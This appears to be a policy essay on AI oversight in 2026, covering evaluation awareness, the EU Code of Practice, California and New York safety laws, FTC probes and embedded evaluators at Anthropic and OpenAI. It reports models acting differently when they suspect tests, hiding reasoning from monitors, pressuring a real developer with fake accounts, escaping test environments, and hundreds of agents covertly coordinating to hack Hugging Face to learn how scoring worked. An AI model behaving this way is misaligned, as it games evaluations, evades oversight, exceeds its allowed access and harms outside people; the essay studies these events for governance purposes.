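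A model can consider this possibility and still behave normally, so the 96 percent figure doesn't mean that 96 percent of the results were wrong. Anthropic used a narrower measure in its own report on Mythos 5.2. It examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43 percent of test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026) criticizes the company in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

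These percentages may also understate the problem, because a model can suspect something without writing it down. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort comparisons between companies. If one model recognizes tests more often than another and behaves better when it does, it will get a better safety score even if the two behave identically in ordinary use. A developer could gain this advantage unintentionally by building a more perceptive model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most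 aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

The disagreement followed a serious accident in July 2026. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards turned off and internet access turned on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

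AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave better or worse, and if it is wrong, it can harm real people.

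### What a test can still support

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence. Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real, but in only 2 percent when it suspects a test, while a sound model never misbehaves. A tester who initially sees a 10 percent chance that the model is flawed runs 20 tests and finds no problems. That chance falls to about 0.1 percent if the model believed the tests were real, but only to about 7 percent if it suspected it was being tested.

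A flawed model that did not suspect a test would have had only a 1 percent chance (0.8²⁰) of passing all 20, so the tester's estimate of the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 0.1 percent. A flawed model that suspected a test every time would have had a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰), so the estimate falls only to about 7 percent. The tester would then need about 220 clean runs to learn as much as from 20 with an unsuspecting model. If a flawed model never slips when it suspects a test, passing tests it suspects does not lower the estimate at all.

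Tests of ability have a similar asymmetry. A model that solves a difficult hacking challenge has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may be holding back. Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has reached a danger threshold than that it hasn't, but a developer that wants to release a model usually needs to show that it hasn't.

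Testers can measure part of the distortion by running the same scenario several times with more or fewer clues that it is a test. If the model behaves the same way each time, detecting the test matters less. If it behaves much better when the clues are obvious, the tester knows not to rely on the good results. This works only if the versions with fewer clues are convincing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can give a test away.

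Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the accident and, by October 1, had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time. It could then resume most of its evaluations. Those precautions were necessary, but a model can more easily recognize a test when it runs on a closed network with restricted access. Records of a model's behavior in ordinary work avoid this trade-off because they require no staged test, but outside evaluators can usually see them only if a company gives them nearly the same access as an employee.

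## Laws that make published commitments enforceable

Government institutes can find problems in a model, but they usually can't penalize its developer. Detailed regulation could impose penalties, but legislators would have to write technical rules for a technology that changes faster than they can amend a law. The EU and several US states have chosen an approach in between, in which a company writes its own safety commitments or signs a set that others drafted, and the law imposes consequences for breaking them.

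*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting could expose the public to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

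### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It doesn't specify how to assess a risk or when a risk is low enough to accept, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail.

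The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the Code. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others contributed, and the Commission published the final text in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most powerful ones.

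A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must examine at least four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it sets tiers and decides in advance which it will accept. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

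The company must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release. It normally has to let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it can't find any or can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten days.

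Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the legal duties behind it either way. A company that signs can show that it meets those duties by following the Code, and the AI Office concentrates on checking whether it does. A company that refuses has to prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. To encourage companies to sign, the AI Office promised to be lenient for the first year with signatories still implementing the Code in good faith.

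Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and some smaller developers signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

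Under the Code, regulators see much more than competitors do. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, which as of June 2026 had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul, could therefore satisfy the Code while giving its rivals very little evidence that it was being careful.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

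The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

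It has few people to do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The first cases came quickly, because AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments that summer and hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and formally requested more (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

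Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. This possible breach is unusually simple to check, because an official can establish whether a report arrived without deciding how dangerous the model was. But both the incident and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened before the Commission could impose fines, which may give the company's lawyers a further defense.

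### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The larger dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the summer's incidents out of the Commission's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on sale, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

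The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." The Act's wording gives this view some support, because it requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the reference to development would apply to much less. A company could answer that it would still apply to further work on models already for sale.

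The exemption does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. On a strict reading, an agent's break-in at another company would not count as such testing, even though it affected the real world, because neither developer intended its agents to attack outsiders. A developer that chose to run a trial outside the laboratory would then have to follow the rules, while one whose agents escaped because of weak containment would be exempt. Legislators seem unlikely to have wanted that result.

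The Commission may try to avoid the problem by focusing on what the companies did before the tests went wrong. Stanciuc, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Code to reassess risks after serious incidents, so it could provide evidence for such a case. But the Code can't settle the dispute about the exemption, because the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

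If the exemption covers all testing before release, a developer could run its most capable models internally for months, with their safeguards removed, and have no obligations to the EU until it decided to sell them.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In California and New York, which have no equivalent of the Code, each large developer writes its own framework and state law requires the company to follow it. Both laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

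| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Bars retaliation against staff who work on serious risks; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | No special protection beyond general labor law |
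| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The attorney general brings the cases in both states. Whistleblower protection affects how likely a case is, because staff can see breaches that never appear in public documents. SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

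In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. The company said in the framework that it would assess each new model for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and assign the model one of three risk tiers in each area. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for three later releases did not include these tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

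OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they do under their frameworks, so a private assessment would address only part of the complaint.

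If a court found three violations, the penalty could not exceed $3 million. Suppose that skipping an assessment lets a company release a model a week early and earn an extra $10 million. A single penalty of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of 3 percent on a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million, which would deter the same breach if the company thought it had more than a 1.7 percent chance of paying. In California, the damage to a company's reputation from losing a case could matter more than the fine, but it is harder to predict.

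SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to require a report. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An alarming attack on another company's computers may therefore meet none of these conditions.

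Legislators had weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). A month after the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October the Trump administration announced that all AI companies must immediately notify it of incidents and fix the problems, according to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

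### When a broken promise is deception

A safety promise can become enforceable without any law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone.

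Suppose a developer's website says its staff monitor every high-risk test around the clock, and a hospital chooses the developer's model partly for that reason. If nobody monitored the tests at weekends, the FTC could argue that the statement was deceptive, even though no law required the monitoring. The FTC's case would be weaker if the website had said the company "aims to monitor high-risk tests appropriately". A developer that publicly withdraws a promise before acting against it is also harder to accuse, except by customers who relied on the old version and missed the change.

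The FTC has long used this approach against companies that break their own privacy policies. In most cases it can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order telling the company to stop, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. Given the pace of AI development, a sanction that took seven years would come much too late to influence the release that prompted it.

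The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over what its spokesperson called potential consumer protection violations (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands to each company run to more than 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators need the marketing materials for a deception case so they can compare what a company told customers with what it did. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a safety promise, and it could end the inquiry without doing so.

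Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors. Such an investigation can be expensive before anyone proves a violation. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

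FTC enforcement is also a blunt way to hold companies to their commitments. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to frighten the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Ferguson may be right about the companies' motives. But if companies come to believe that scrutiny depends on their relations with the administration, they will work on those relations instead of keeping their promises.

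### What California pleaded against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws rather than SB 53. They are the state's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with ending a public nuisance.

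The unfair competition claim resembles an FTC deception case. According to the complaint, OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations have not yet gone to trial.

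Section 17200 covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, so a breach of another law can support a claim under it. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would be needed to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the total could be far larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it can be brought even against a developer that has made none. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers people who use computers connected to the internet, whatever the company told them, and the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger. But a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, with no agreed standard to consult.

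The state had been investigating the attack since August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the attorney general of OpenAI's home state struggled to find out what had happened inside the company despite having legal powers to demand evidence.

### Will companies promise less?

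Penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a strong promise is worth $20 million to a developer in customer trust, and the developer sees a 5 percent chance that it will break the promise and have to pay. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000, so the developer makes the promise. With a penalty of $600 million, the larger fine that deterred a breach in the earlier example, the expected cost is $30 million, so the developer does better to make a weaker promise.

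When publication is mandatory, developers can't choose to promise nothing. Large developers in California must have a framework that covers certain subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, secure model weights and use outside evaluators. These frameworks can still be vague. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune about the rules, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Ziosi says California still has to decide how much detail frameworks should contain as it puts the law into practice.

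Rules can go further by setting minimum content for companies' commitments. The EU's Code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess, and requires the company to define what would make each one unacceptable. A company can still choose a lenient definition. To prevent that, regulators would have to set the danger level themselves, and they chose this design because they doubted they could do that well.

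A weaker promise might also be more useful to competitors if they can rely on it. The assurance game requires 50 percent confidence, which a modest promise kept 90 percent of the time easily exceeds and an ambitious one kept 40 percent of the time does not reach. The modest promise helps only if it still covers the precautions that matter.

Companies have rewritten their frameworks since these laws appeared, and the changes give mixed evidence for the prediction that they would promise less. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits the prediction. But Anthropic blamed competition, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their exceptions for careless rivals in early 2025, before California passed the law. The EU's AI Act was already law by then, so the dates don't rule out a legal motive, but they give little support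 for one.

Companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, and calls its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. A company can keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where a breach is less likely to violate SB 53. Breaking those promises would still risk a deception case, because consumer protection law applies to public statements whatever the company calls them.

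In OpenAI's case, however, the document written for regulators covers more risks than the voluntary framework. It includes loss of control, which the Midas Project says the voluntary framework leaves out, and its four risk categories are the four that the EU's Code requires. Requiring minimum content seems to have led OpenAI to make a broader promise, although it may not have kept it.

If the attorney general agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI could start publishing the missing tiers or rewrite its framework to replace them with a looser threshold for future models. SB 53 allows tiers but does not require them, and it lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's Code, however, requires tiers for each of the four risks, so OpenAI could not drop them there without breaking a commitment it has signed.

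## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

OpenAI let three outside researchers with no legal powers investigate on site how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. They published a detailed account before California's attorney general subpoenaed the company in September 2026.

Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organization but work inside a developer, often for months, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them as part of a wider plan to slow AI development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. By mid-November both companies had agreements with their first evaluators. But the companies let evaluators in voluntarily and keep some control over what they can publish.

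### What an evaluator can see from inside

Testers who receive a finished model see only what it does in their tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses some of the worst dangers, which could come from a company's own use of a model long before release, such as a model secretly tampering with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on how the company runs the model, including whether its monitoring covers every copy and how staff respond to alerts. A finished model may also behave well only because it detects signs that it is being tested.

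Access to unreleased models can change an outsider's view of how fast AI is advancing. Including these models makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could make that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, could place the unreleased models on a timeline because it knew when each became available to most of the company's employees.

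People inside a company also know things that no test of a model would reveal. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about one of its risk reports.

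Outsiders can test a company's defenses as well as its models. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, the testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both exercises.

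### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

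OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to coordinate, and the attack lasted several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), working together let them pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. A tester who later examined one copy of the finished model would probably have missed this coordination, because it required hundreds of copies running at once.

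OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the report with some good practical fixes but finds that it mostly confirms what was already known and contains little reflection on OpenAI's decision-making and safety culture. METR's account surprised him, even though he had long expected AI systems to behave in roughly this way.

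The three investigators had only six days on site and arrived after the damage was done. A permanent team might have noticed the message board sooner, but OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access and did not stop the agents for days. Outsiders with an employee's access can overlook the same things employees do, but unlike employees, they can publish what they find without first persuading a manager.

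### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

US bank supervisors do have such authority. Federal examiners work full-time at the largest banks. The law entitles them to inspect a bank's records, and the bank can't make them leave. The agencies that employ them can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its executives.

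In the game from the first section, bank supervisors supply both the chance of detection and the penalty, while embedded evaluators supply only the chance of detection. Any penalty has to come from someone who reads the evaluators' report, such as a customer, an investor or a regulator, so AI evaluators need to be able to publish their findings much more than bank examiners do. US bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, which works because their agencies can act on them in private.

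Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found some of the bank's problems but had not done enough to get them fixed. Those supervisors could still have forced the bank to act, whereas METR's team at Anthropic could only warn the company and the public.

### How the terms of access have changed

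METR's first review of this kind for Anthropic was much less ambitious. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Anthropic staff also answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews.

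METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not expose. The review also seems to have improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, although METR had also added new ones to the list.

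Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it had redacted from its report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on.

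In early 2026 METR tried a similar exercise with four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any redactions noted in the report.

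Redaction mattered much more in METR's next large project at Anthropic, which assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material.

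While that project was still under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, says the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, says their access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

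Coverage of the announcement was confusing about how much control Anthropic has over what METR publishes. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These reports can both be true, because redactions could remove some of the evidence that would have convinced readers while leaving METR's conclusions intact.

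OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research lab Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep out of the published report |
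|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 pilot review at Anthropic | Unredacted risk report, an internal critique, written answers and interviews | Anthropic's checklist answers, and sensitive details in its own report |
| METR's research-speed assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Certain sensitive findings, but Anthropic has no veto over conclusions |
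| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and the researchers who can explain them | Confidential evidence, and unconfirmed information from conversations with staff |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about conversations is stricter. If a researcher mentioned over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the researcher had said.

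This rule is defensible because the researcher may have been mistaken or joking. But staff judgment is one of the main things an embedded evaluator can learn about and an ordinary tester can't, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over whether the public hears about it.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can test versions of the model saved during training and read records of what the model did, and it sets its own priorities within that run. In the second, it will test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will examine the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent scrutiny.

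OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't give assessors employee-level access. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a separate commitment it made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

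The pilots also fall short of what GovAI researchers recommended in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for what an evaluator does about an urgent problem. Frequent reports shorten the time a breach can stay hidden. If each round of the repeated game in the first section lasts a month and the discount factor is 0.8, cooperation survives when cheating stays hidden for four months but not for five. Quarterly reports would probably reveal cheating in time, but half-yearly reports might not.

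### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is accelerating

The research-speed assessment is the best example so far of what such access can produce. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

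Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

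METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup. If the pace of progress has doubled and the causes simply add up, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR considered its estimate of AI's share very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

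In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster on average. METR gave these answers little weight, and even if they are accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. For example, half the time needed to improve a model might go to writing code and analyzing results, and the other half to waiting for training runs. Doing the first half 12 times faster would then cut the total time to about 54 percent of the original, making the project about 1.8 times as fast.

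Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most worrying finding in the assessment, but readers can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions left readers depending on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

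Anthropic told METR it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's reason is serious because rivals that can see how close they are to each other may become less careful. Research speed is especially difficult because the evidence that a company has crossed a danger threshold is largely the same evidence that shows its lead. If that evidence also explains how the company got faster, publishing it could help a rival cross the same threshold.

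A government could obtain material that the public can't see. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration. Subpoenas don't always produce much, as California found with OpenAI, but METR's table would at least give Congress a list of what to ask for.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

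These ties could influence METR without anyone acting dishonestly. An evaluator may give a friend the benefit of the doubt on a close question, and estimates of research speed involve many close questions. But the people who know enough to evaluate a frontier developer often come from the same small community as its staff, while an accounting firm can choose from a much larger pool. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

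METR's record is the best evidence that it can be critical. In May 2026 METR rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and its objections included the sample size and Anthropic's framing. In November METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold for automated research months earlier.

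But METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in both the 2025 pilot review and the November review. Nobody has yet seen an embedded evaluator conclude that a company's models pose a high risk of catastrophe while the company wants to keep going. Such a disagreement would put much more pressure on both sides.

The companies don't seem to have much financial influence over METR. It took no payment from Anthropic for the research-speed assessment, although it accepted free tokens (use of Anthropic's models), mostly for analyzing data. In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. METR says several AI companies have given it access and tokens. But an evaluator that specializes in working inside companies depends heavily on such access, and may worry about losing it after a harsh report.

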